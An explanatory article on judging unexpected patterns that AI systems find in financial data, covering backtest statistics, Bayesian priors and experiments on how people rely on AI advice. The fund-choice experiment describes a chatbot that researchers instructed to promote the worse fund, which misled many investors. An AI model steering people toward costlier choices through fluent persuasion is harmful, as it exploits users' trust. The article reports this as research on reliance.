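# How far to rely on unexpected patterns that AI finds in financial data

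## What it means for AI to surface an unexpected financial pattern

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that analyse financial data search company accounts, share prices and similar records for *patterns*, which are regularities in past data that may or may not hold in future. Some reported patterns do not answer a question the user asked. For example, an analyst might ask a system to update a dataset or test one idea, and the output might also show that a certain accounting ratio tends to precede poor share returns. An *unexpected pattern* is one that the user had no hypothesis about before the system reported it.

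An unexpected pattern that AI finds in financial data could, if real, be worth money or point to a misstatement in a company's accounts. But it is hard to judge, because the user has no earlier view to compare it with and often did not choose the method. The output also looks much the same whether the pattern is real, an accident of the sample or the result of a coding mistake. Most users don't have time to check everything, so they must decide how much to rely on the output. *Reliance* means how far a decision follows the system's output, as distinct from trust, which is an attitude.

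Many investment firms now use AI in work where it could find unexpected patterns. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler surveyed 107 people at hedge funds, private equity firms and venture capital firms for *AI's Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities and Challenges* (2026), and every respondent reported moderate or large use of AI in investment research, portfolio optimisation or trading. The firm lists "surfacing new signals" among the benefits, but that is its own assessment, and the figures on use don't show how many of the signals made money.

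### Three kinds of system

Machine-learning models that score many variables have the longest record in finance. The user supplies a table with dozens or thousands of characteristics for each company, such as size, debt or recent returns, and the model fits a formula that predicts future returns from them. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared the main methods and found that decision trees and neural networks did best, because these allow for variables that matter only in combination. All the methods agreed on the strongest predictors, which were versions of momentum (a share's recent returns), liquidity (how easily it trades) and volatility (how much its price moves). *Variable selection for minimum-variance portfolios* (2025) adds the squares and pairwise products of company characteristics to the original set, which gives its algorithms 4,610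 predictors to choose from, although it aims to find low-risk portfolios.

The user of such a model typically sees a ranking of characteristics by importance. *Deep Learning for Conditional Asset Pricing Models* (2025) produces its ranking by sensitivity analysis, which changes one characteristic and measures how far the predictions move. Most characteristics score close to zero and about 20 stand out. *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* (2026) ranks 150 characteristics twice, once for the part of the return that compensates investors for risk and once for the remainder, which investors call alpha. Market-related characteristics account for 39% of the importance for the risk part and 17% for alpha.

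In this kind of output, an unexpected pattern is an item with a surprising rank, such as an obscure balance-sheet item in ninth place. The item's score measures how heavily the model's predictions depend on it. The score alone doesn't show the direction of the effect or its size in money, and the item may matter only in combination with others.

Language-model assistants that write and run analysis code show more of their work. The user types a question in ordinary language, and the assistant returns a prose explanation, the commented code and its output. In principle the user can read every step, but they can still miss an error. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical analyst at an online seller who asks how many items bought in November were returned. The assistant answers 5, and the analyst reads the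 explanation, skims the code and accepts the number. Two colleagues who did the analysis themselves got 2, because they counted distinct products and the assistant had counted units. The code ran without error, and nothing about the answer looked wrong. A user checking an unexpected pattern is in a worse position than this analyst, because probably no colleague has already done the same analysis, and there is no original question to check the answer against.

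Research agents go further and run the whole cycle of proposing, testing and discarding trading rules without a person directing each step. Huang and Fan (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, built one around a language model to predict daily share returns. Their agent starts with ten variables, mostly from prices and trading volume, and combines them into formulas. Separate code tests each formula on past data against fixed thresholds. Formulas that meet two of the thresholds enter a library, clear failures are dropped, and the rest wait for further checks. The agent then proposes new formulas based on the logged results.

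The user receives the library, in this case 12 formulas, each with a name and a short economic rationale. Huang and Fan selected the formulas using data up to December 2020 and then tested them on the years 2021 to 2024. One formula lost about 1% a year and another gained 39%. They report that a simple combination of all 12 earned 54.81% a year before trading costs.

Researchers have automated the same kind of search on company accounts, along with writing up the results. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, mined over 30,000 potential predictors, kept the 95 that passed their tests, and used language models to write hundreds of complete academic papers about them. A reader of one of these papers would see a single tested finding and an argument for it, but how much the finding is worth also depends on how many predictors were searched.

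### An invented finding: prepaid expenses and share returns

Suppose an investment firm asks a research agent to update its database of company accounts. The agent does this and also reports, without being asked, that companies whose prepaid expenses grow most relative to last year's sales later underperform. The firm, the agent and the figures that follow are invented.

Prepaid expenses are payments for things a company has yet to receive, such as next year's insurance or rent. Accountants record them as an asset and deduct them from profit later. If a company had sales of $500 million last year and its prepaid expenses have since risen from $10 million to $15 million, the change in prepaid expenses divided by last year's sales is 5/500, or 1%. Real searches produce ratios of this form. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated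 29,315 ratios from 242 accounting and market variables. They either divided one item by another or divided the change in one item by the previous value of another.

The agent's evidence is a *backtest*, a simulation of how a trading rule would have performed on past data. The rule buys shares in the slowest growers and sells short the fastest growers, which means borrowing their shares, selling them, and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Together, the two sides form a *long-short portfolio*, whose return is the return on the shares bought minus the return on the shares sold short. If the whole market rises, the gain on the shares bought offsets most of the loss on the shares sold short, provided the two groups are about equally sensitive to the market.

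This portfolio earned an average of 0.60% a month over 240 months. That is 60 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point, the unit investors often use for such figures. This is an ordinary size for a pattern from this sort of search. When Chen and colleagues sorted their strategies into five groups by past return, giving each share equal weight, the group at one extreme averaged 59 basis points a month in absolute value.

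The monthly returns had a standard deviation of 3.1%, so a month at −2.5% or at +3.7% would have been nothing unusual. With swings of that size, luck could account for part of the average, or all of it. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, write the measured performance of a strategy as

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the strategy's actual performance and ε is luck. Nobody observes μ. For a single strategy chosen in advance, however, the *standard error* gives the typical size of ε. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, if the months are independent of one another: 3.1% / √240 = 0.20%.

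Dividing the average by its standard error gives the *t-statistic*, 0.60 / 0.20 = 3.0. To interpret it, statisticians start from the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no real pattern (μ = 0) and the result is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least this far from zero. For a t-statistic of 3.0 it is 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, counting results in both directions ("two-sided"). This does not mean there is a 0.27% probability that the pattern is false, because the calculation assumes there is no pattern and so cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true. The p-value also applies to a single test, and the agent may have run thousands.

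The *Sharpe ratio* compares return with risk. It is the average return in excess of the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. In a long-short portfolio, the sale of one side pays for the purchase of the other, so analysts usually treat the whole return as excess return. The monthly ratio is 0.60 / 3.1 = 0.194. Over a year, the average return grows twelvefold but the standard deviation grows only by √12, so the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.194 × √12 = 0.67. The t-statistic is the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the years of data, or 0.67 × √20 = 3.0. A high t-statistic can therefore come from a fairly modest rule with a long record, as it does here. Nine of the 12 formulas in Huang and Fan's library had Sharpe ratios above 0.67 before costs, though they trade daily.

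All the figures for the prepaid-expenses rule are *in-sample*, meaning they come from the same 240 months in which the agent found the pattern. The firm has no *out-of-sample* data yet, meaning data that played no part in finding it. Returns can be much lower out of sample. The extreme group of strategies in Chen and colleagues' study averaged 59 basis points a month over the previous 30 years and 49 in the following year. For 2004–2020 alone, the two averages were 60 and 27. These averages cover many strategies, and a single ratio can do much better or worse.

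### Pattern, forecast, cause and recommendation

A sentence such as "companies with fast-growing prepaid expenses underperform" can contain several claims. The weakest is that the fast growers in this sample did worse over these 240 months. If the data and the code are correct, that claim is true of the past, even if the pattern arose by luck.

A forecast adds the claim that the difference will continue, which may not hold even when the pattern in past data is strong. One example is a real ratio close to the invented one, the growth in interest expense relative to the previous year's total assets. Using data up to 2003, Chen and Dim estimated that buying companies with low values of this ratio and selling those with high values would have a Sharpe ratio of 1.47. Over the next ten years, the strategy achieved 1.63. Using data up to 2013, they made a similar estimate of 1.40, which put the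 strategy at the top of their list, but it achieved only 0.49 from 2014 to 2020.

A causal claim needs further evidence, because the backtest fits at least two explanations. Managers may record costs as prepaid expenses to raise this year's profit, and the shares fall when those costs reduce later profits. Or investors may overpay for companies that are expanding quickly, and prepaid expenses rise along with everything else. The second explanation has some indirect support, since Chen and colleagues found that growth in inventories, liabilities, and property and equipment also preceded lower returns. A trader could profit without knowing which explanation is right, as long as the pattern continues.

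A recommendation depends on things outside the data, including what the user already owns, how much loss they can tolerate and what it costs to act. For example, Huang and Fan charged their combined portfolio 3 basis points on the value of each trade. Because the portfolio trades every day, these costs cut its cumulative return over four years from 465% to 306%.

The user's decision determines which of these claims they need. If the firm wants to trade on the prepaid-expenses finding, it needs the forecast to be right, and if the forecast is wrong, the firm will be slow to find out. After one year of live trading, the standard error of the average monthly return would be 3.1% / √12, about 0.9%, which is too large to distinguish a monthly return of 0.60% from zero.

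An auditor might use the same finding to decide which companies to question, and ask one with a sudden jump in prepaid expenses for the contracts behind it. The cause matters here, because a balance that grows with the business does not suggest misreporting. But a mistaken query wastes perhaps a few hours, and the contracts are evidence independent of the agent.

A lending rule is the hardest of these uses to justify. A bank that charges more to companies above some threshold, or refuses them, applies the pattern to every applicant, and the companies it refuses cannot show that they would have repaid. The backtest also measured share returns, but the bank needs to know about default, and a company's shares can do badly for years while it repays its loans on time.

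## Calibrated reliance and how far users depart from it

Some studies of AI advice measure only trust, not reliance. For example, *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports how trustworthy more than 1,000 US adults found hypothetical financial information from AI and from a professional. The answers don't show how many people would have moved money because of that information. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice.

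*Calibrated reliance* means relying on a system's findings more where they are more often right and less where they are more often wrong. A firm would waste money on false patterns if it traded on every one its agent reported, but it would miss the real ones if it ignored them all.

How well a user can calibrate depends on the kind of mistakes the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which a person can't tell apart from correct results. If a system often makes mistakes about companies that have recently merged, for example, a user who notices this can discount findings that depend on those companies. If the errors are random, the user does best to rely on either the system or their own judgement throughout, whichever is right more often.

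### A two-part measure

It is harder than it looks to measure whether someone relies on AI well. If a person and a system give the same correct answer, the person may have followed the system or may have known the answer already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They count only the cases in which the two disagree at first and one of them is right, and they calculate two rates:

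- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

Suppose four analysts each judge a set of patterns as real or false and then see a system's verdicts. Each analyst disagrees with the system 50 times. The system is right in 30 of those cases and the analyst in 20.

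| Analyst | Switches to correct verdicts (of 30) | Keeps correct answers (of 20) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right in the end (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| Never follows | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Tosses a coin | 15 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Selective | 24 | 14 | 80% | 70% | 38 |

The two rates add up to 100% for the analysts who always follow, never follow or toss a coin, and on average for anyone else whose decision to follow doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. The selective analyst's rates add up to 150%, so this analyst is telling good verdicts from bad ones. You couldn't see that from how often the analyst follows the advice. The selective analyst follows 30 of the 50 verdicts (24 right and 6 wrong) and gets 38 answers right, but someone who followed 30 at random would get only about 26 right.

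Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI adviser was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right half the time. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Half the participants also saw explanations of the advice. Those who saw the advice alone had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%.

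People switched in about 30% of cases when the advice was right and in about 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly stuck to their first answer and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take how often people kept their answer when the advice was wrong as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

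The measure doesn't fit the prepaid-expenses finding directly, because the firm had no earlier answer. The nearest substitute for that answer is what the firm would have done without the agent, which is not to trade on prepaid expenses. Acting on a false pattern would then count as relying too much, and ignoring a real one as relying too little. A well-calibrated firm would act on a much larger share of the real patterns than of the false ones, but calculating those shares requires knowing which patterns are real. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from experiments because experimenters know the right answers to their own questions.

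### Adopting wrong answers

People in the hotel-review experiment relied too little on good advice, but in other settings people rely too much on bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments and 9,593 trials, their 1,372 participants worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

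In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short justification either way. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct, about 25 points higher than people working alone, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, about 14 points lower.

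These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. When they did consult it, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. A user's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked anything.

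The difference from the hotel reviews probably has to do with when people got advice. Schemmer and colleagues made people commit to an answer before they saw any. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask before they had an answer of their own, and may have asked mainly when they were stuck.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Across the pooled data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, whether people had correct help, wrong help or none. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it changed how well people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy depended far more on whether its answers were correct than on time pressure. Under time pressure, they got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 12% when it was wrong.

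Incentives and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. The share of correct answers they followed also rose slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave gave the incentives and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Even these participants adopted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

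### Experiments with financial decisions

Investment decisions are harder to judge than answers to puzzles, because a good decision can still lose money. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by asking participants to choose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index and differed only in fees, so the right choice did not depend on the market. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. Before any change in the index, someone investing 100 units at a time keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second, so the second is better. The first is better for anyone investing 66 units or less at a time.

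The experiment had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 acted as investors. Some investors chatted with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. Others chatted with a person who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
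|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Telling investors in the bank version that the bank might gain from their choice made no detectable difference. The professionals' results were close to the chatbot's, but only 200 investors received the professionals' advice, so that comparison is uncertain.

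These figures give a rough version of the two-part measure if we assume that nobody moved away from the fund the chatbot promoted. On that assumption, good advice corrected about 65% of the investors who would have chosen badly (23.5 of 36.3 points), and bad advice misled about 46% of those who would have chosen well (29.3 of 63.7 points). Investors therefore distinguished good advice from bad to some degree, but their reliance on the chatbot was far from calibrated.

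Even investors who did well without advice were often misled by bad advice. Among those who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot argued for the worse one. Some of them may have been using a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower percentage fee, that happened to give them the right answer but that a good argument could persuade them to abandon.

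The model in this experiment gave bad advice because it was instructed to mislead. When asked neutrally, the same model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 checks. A research agent's errors are more likely to come from chance or a coding mistake, but its explanation can be just as fluent, and the reader sees only the explanation and the numbers.

An earlier experiment used real bank customers and real loans. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank in autumn 2021 and analysed the decisions of 130 customers. Each customer saw ten personal loans, had €100 to invest in each, and made investment decisions before and after receiving advice. Some customers heard that the advice came from AI, and others that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group received the banker-and-AI advice but heard only about the banker.

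On four of the loans, AI alone and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched it 79.2% of the time if they believed a banker had been involved and 68.3% if they believed it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for other differences, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Customers who didn't know that AI was involved followed the advice about as often as those who did, so the gap seems to have come from the mention of a banker.

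The banker did not make the advice more accurate, as both sets of recommendations were right on seven of the ten loans. Customers' reliance was therefore not calibrated, because they followed the banker's version more closely for a reason unrelated to accuracy. They still earned more by doing so, since advice that is right 70% of the time is usually worth following. The same habit would have cost them money if the advice had been worse.

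Two further sets of experiments compared AI directly with human experts, with different results. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people and real incentives. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them.

In the other set, researchers showed 1,800 American investors a forecast that the S&P 500 share index would return 5% over the next year. They kept the wording the same but attributed the forecast to Goldman Sachs analysts, analysts using AI, or an AI model. On average, investors moved their own forecast about half of the way towards 5%. They moved less if they believed the analysts had used AI, and they rated the forecast from AI alone as the least credible. Money Management's *Do consumers trust AI generated advice* reports that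 600 participants in a follow-up still reacted negatively when the researchers identified the AI as a familiar product, ChatGPT.

### Why some people avoid AI advice and others prefer it

Researchers call a reluctance to follow algorithms *algorithm aversion* and the reverse *algorithm appreciation*. Yang and colleagues list several causes of aversion that others have proposed: people may forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, doubt that a machine can handle subjective questions, or hesitate when a lot is at stake.

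The finance experiments only partly support these ideas. The bank customers had not seen the AI make any mistakes before they decided, so intolerance of errors can't explain why they followed it less. Subjectivity can't explain it either, because whether a borrower will default isn't a subjective question. The evidence for the role of risk is stronger, since mentioning a banker made a difference of 21 points on the riskier loans and no clear difference on the safer ones. In an online follow-up, Yang and colleagues traced the effect to emotional trust in the adviser and found no sign that people expected a banker to improve accuracy.

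A simpler explanation is that the experiments compared different things. In the S&P 500 experiment and on the four loans with identical advice, only the label changed, and people preferred the human label. In the fund experiment, the chatbot and the people each wrote their own arguments, so a preference for the AI could come from what it wrote. Merkle's results also fit this explanation. When participants could choose their adviser in advance, most picked the professional, but those who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, similarly describes research in which people consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones.

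Greubel and colleagues tested whether better arguments explained the chatbot's advantage. They had GPT-5 mini score each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and controlling for this score shrank the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. This evidence is limited because GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side of the conversations and may rate its own style more highly. When the researchers also controlled for features such as tone and readability, the remaining advantage was 6.3 points.

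The dates might matter too. The bank experiment took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the fund experiment in 2026. People may have grown used to AI advice in between. But the experiments also differed in design, so comparing them can't separate the effects of date and design.

An analyst who reads the agent's full write-up of the prepaid-expenses finding, with its backtest and economic story, may be too easily convinced, since their position is similar to that of the investors who chatted with the chatbot. A manager who hears only that "the AI found something" may instead dismiss the finding too quickly because of the AI label. The savings-bank result suggests that the manager will take the finding more seriously if the analyst presents it under their own name, even if the analyst has checked nothing.

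### When the user had no question

In all of these experiments, people knew what they were deciding before they saw the AI's answer. They had a review to classify, a puzzle to solve or a fund to choose. The firm wasn't asking about prepaid expenses beforehand, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

Users may be more likely to accept a pattern that AI finds if they have no earlier view of their own. Bank customers whose first decision agreed with the advice were 27 percentage points more likely to end up following it than those whose first decision went against it, after adjustment for other differences. Someone who has never thought about prepaid expenses has no earlier opinion to weigh against the advice, and a plausible explanation of why they matter may be the first one they hear.

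An unexpected finding could also make users more careful. Shaw and Nave suggest that an unexpected answer can prompt people to think harder, but their experiments did not test this. Users can also ignore a finding they did not request, whereas participants in the experiments had to give an answer. A firm that receives hundreds of findings a month might ignore nearly all of them, including the real ones.

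An experiment on calibrated reliance would need to plant real and false patterns in a dataset, give users an unrelated task, and record which patterns they acted on. The share of real patterns they acted on minus the share of false ones would measure calibration without requiring users to have a prior opinion.

### How slowly returns show who was right

Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they were told immediately whether each answer was right. Investors see only returns, and a few years of returns are weak evidence of whether a rule works.

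Many researchers treat a t-statistic of about 2 as the minimum for taking a single result seriously, since chance alone would produce one that far from zero about 5% of the time. The t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the years of data, so reaching 2 takes (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years. If the prepaid-expenses rule keeps its backtest Sharpe ratio of 0.67 in live trading, it needs about 9 years. If its real Sharpe ratio is half as large, it needs about 36. A drop of that size would not be unusual, given how much returns from searches of this kind shrank after 2004.

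Luck typically moves the measured t-statistic by about 1 in either direction, so a rule whose expected t-statistic is 2 after 9 years has only an even chance of reaching 2 by then. After 20 years, the same rule has about an 84% chance of reaching 2.

A single year's result can easily mislead. If annual returns follow a bell curve, a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.67 still loses money in about one year in four, while a worthless rule makes money, before costs, in one year in two. Suppose the firm initially gives its rule a 50% chance of having that Sharpe ratio and a 50% chance of being worthless. If it knows only whether the first year was profitable, it should raise the probability that the rule works to 60% after a profit or lower it to 33% after a loss. Neither result would justify a large change in how much the firm relies on the agent.

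People may well react more strongly than that. Merkle found that participants' preference for ChatGPT's recommendations weakened when they saw how their investments were doing along the way, and argues that the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. A firm that checks its profits every month could drop a real pattern after a bad quarter, or put more money into a false pattern after a good quarter.

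A firm can learn faster about the agent than about any one of its findings. Suppose the firm tracks nine rules from the same agent, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.67 and returns independent of the others. An equal mix of the nine has a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 × √9 = 2.0, so one year is enough for an expected t-statistic of 2. That would be some evidence that the agent's findings are worth something on average, but it wouldn't show which are real. In practice the rules' returns would probably be correlated, for example because several rules bet against fast-growing companies, so learning would take longer.

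Lenders have a clearer outcome to learn from, because a finished loan was either repaid or not. Yang and colleagues trained their AI on more than a million past loans and tested it on others not used in training, where it predicted default correctly 73% of the time. A user can use a figure like that to decide how far to rely on the AI from the first day, provided new borrowers resemble the old ones.

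Auditors can learn even faster, because a company may send the contracts behind a prepaid-expenses balance within days of a query. If 10 of the first 50 queries uncover a real problem, the success rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the audit firm can decide whether the queries are worth the time. To estimate how many problems the agent missed, the firm would also have to query some companies at random.

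## What unexpectedness says about whether a pattern is real

Live returns take years to show whether a trading rule works, so a firm must judge a new finding on other grounds, such as how plausible the pattern was before the system reported it. Many people treat a surprising result as probably wrong, and the argument for doing so is sound, but it applies only to some kinds of surprise.

### Three senses of "unexpected"

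A pattern can be new to the user but well documented elsewhere. Chen and colleagues ran their search on data from 1963 to 1980. The 20 accounting items that gave the strongest results all fitted themes that researchers have published on, often decades after 1980. These themes include inventory growth, share issuance and *accruals* (the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it takes in). An analyst who had never heard of accruals would be surprised by such a finding today, but only because they hadn't read the research.

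The prepaid-expenses finding is partly an example of this. Prepaid expenses reduce cash before they reduce profit, so their growth is one component of accruals. The exact ratio may be new, but related measures are well known.

Other patterns are new to everyone. In *The Scientific Outlook in Financial Economics*, Harvey (2017) describes asking a research assistant to group US shares by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify them on an exchange, and to find the best long-short portfolio. The best one had a t-statistic of 3.23 and an average return well above the market's, and its returns were almost unrelated to the market or other known patterns. The result was meaningless, as Harvey intended, because the assistant had picked it from thousands of portfolios.

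If nobody has reported a pattern before, that is some evidence that it isn't real. Many researchers have searched the same US accounts and prices, and one of them would probably have noticed a strong and lasting pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because traders who find a profitable pattern have reason to keep it secret.

A pattern can also contradict a well-supported belief. The standard model of share returns predicts that shares with a higher *beta*, or greater sensitivity to the market, earn more on average. Suppose the market earns 6% a year above the risk-free rate. Shares with a beta of 0.5 should then earn 3% above that rate and shares with a beta of 1.5 should earn 9% above it, so buying the first group and selling the second should lose 6% a year. If this portfolio broke even, it would beat the prediction by 6 percentage points. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There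 a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, discuss evidence that low-beta shares do better than the model predicts.

A recent AI result challenges another such belief, that competition among investors quickly removes easy profits. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 20 shares an AI system rated highest earned 0.184% a day (about 46% a year) more than their exposure to six known factors would explain, with a t-statistic of 2.46.

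A pattern that is new only to the user is no less likely to be real for that reason. Surprise is direct evidence of whether a pattern is real only if the pattern is new to everyone or contradicts a well-supported belief.

### Why a surprising finding may well be false

The argument against surprising findings is that a surprising pattern was unlikely to be real before anyone looked at the data, and the data can raise that probability only by a limited amount. If the starting probability was low enough, the pattern is still unlikely to be real afterwards.

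Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor.

The *prior odds* are the odds that the pattern is real, judged before seeing the data. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are if the pattern is real than if it is not.

Harvey illustrates the role of the prior with three experiments that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1962. A musicologist tells Mozart's scores from Haydn's ten times out of ten. Ten times out of ten, a woman correctly says whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. A man in a bar claims that alcohol lets him see the future, and calls ten coin tosses correctly. Someone guessing would manage any of these once in 1,024 attempts, so the p-values are the same. But most people would believe the musicologist,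 and hardly anyone would believe the man in the bar. If you thought beforehand that his claim had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, ten correct calls should raise that chance to about one in a thousand at most.

The Bayes factor depends on how large we assume the true average return is if the pattern is real. If the prepaid-expenses rule's true average return is 0.30% a month, half the measured figure, the measured t-statistic of 3.0 is about 29 times more probable than it would be with no pattern. If the true average is 0.10%, it is only about 4 times more probable. The factor is largest if the true average equals the 0.60% that the agent measured.

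Harvey recommends calculating this best case, because it needs no assumption about the size of the effect. He writes the ratio the other way up, with the probability of the data under the null hypothesis on top, so the best case for the pattern is the smallest value. This is the *minimum Bayes factor*:

minimum Bayes factor = exp(−t²/2).

For t = 3.0, the minimum Bayes factor is exp(−4.5), or about 1/90, so the data favour the pattern by at most 90 to 1. If the pattern had a 1% prior probability of being real, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The odds after seeing the data are then at most 90 to 99, a probability of at most about 48%.

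The best case overstates the evidence, because nobody would have predicted exactly 0.60% in advance. Harvey also gives a stricter version for a user who thinks small effects are more likely than large ones and has no view on their direction. The formula is −e × p × ln(p), where p is the p-value and e is about 2.718. For the prepaid-expenses finding, it gives about 1/23.

| Probability before the data | Highest probability afterwards (90 to 1) | Highest probability afterwards, stricter version (23 to 1) |
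|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 72% |
| 1% | 48% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 2% |

Every row has the same p-value, 0.0027. A user who takes it to mean that the pattern is almost certainly real is implicitly assuming that the pattern was fairly plausible to begin with.

The same formula shows how much evidence a surprising pattern needs. If a pattern has a 20% prior probability of being real, the probability that it isn't real can fall to 5% only if the t-statistic is at least 2.94. If the prior is 1%, the t-statistic must be at least 3.88. The prepaid-expenses rule would need about 33 years of equally good returns to reach 3.88, and it has 20 years.

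The AI system's share picks have weaker statistical support, despite their much larger return. Their t-statistic of 2.46 is at most about 21 times as likely if the effect is real as it is if there is no effect. Someone who gave the effect a 1% chance of being real beforehand should now give it no more than 17%.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The weak point is the assumption that a surprising pattern had a low probability, because the user needs some basis for estimating that probability.

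### Where a defensible prior comes from

The best starting point is how often similar patterns have turned out to be real. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, used about 29,000 accounting ratios from the search by Chen and colleagues to estimate how many could be worthless. If all of them were, chance alone would put about 38.3% of the t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5. Only about 21.5% were in that range. Even if every ratio in the range were worthless, worthless ratios could make up at most 21.5/38.3, or 56%, of the total.

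At least 44% of the ratios therefore had some real relation to returns. The prepaid-expenses ratio has the same form as many of them, so the firm could take 44% as its prior. The probability that the pattern is real would then be at most about 99%, or 95% on the stricter version. Ticker letters belong to a very different class. Harvey notes that the p-values from his exercise were spread evenly, as they would be if no letter had any effect. His portfolio is therefore far less credible than the prepaid-expenses rule, even though its t-statistic was slightly higher.

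In the 44% figure, "real" means only that a ratio's average return was not exactly zero. A ratio that truly earned 0.02% a month would count, even though trading costs would consume the profit. Chen also did not examine whether the patterns were stable over time. A firm that wants to trade needs to know what share of similar ratios earned enough to cover costs, and that share must be smaller than 44%.

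Much of the disagreement about how many published patterns are false also comes from differing definitions of "false". In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) argued that a new pattern needs a t-statistic above 3.0 and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. Chen estimates that at least 75% are true. He calculates that even their main chart implies that at most 35% are false, and argues that they counted findings below their higher threshold as false. But a pattern with a t-statistic of 2.5 may be real even if the evidence for it is modest.

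A mechanism can also raise the prior, if it gave reason to expect the pattern before anyone saw it. Harvey compares two published results with similar t-statistics. For the claim that companies with clever ticker symbols outperform (t = 2.66), he sets a prior of 2% that the effect is real and finds a 59% to 84% probability that there is no effect. For the claim that profitable companies earn higher returns (t = 2.92), he sets a prior of 20%, and the probability of no effect is 5% to 12%. The priors are his own judgements, and another reader could choose different ones.

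An explanation invented after seeing the result deserves less credit. Harvey finds a theory more convincing if it also predicts something new. For example, if fast-growing prepaid expenses are a sign of overstated profits, the same companies' profits should fall later. The firm could check that in the accounts without using share returns.

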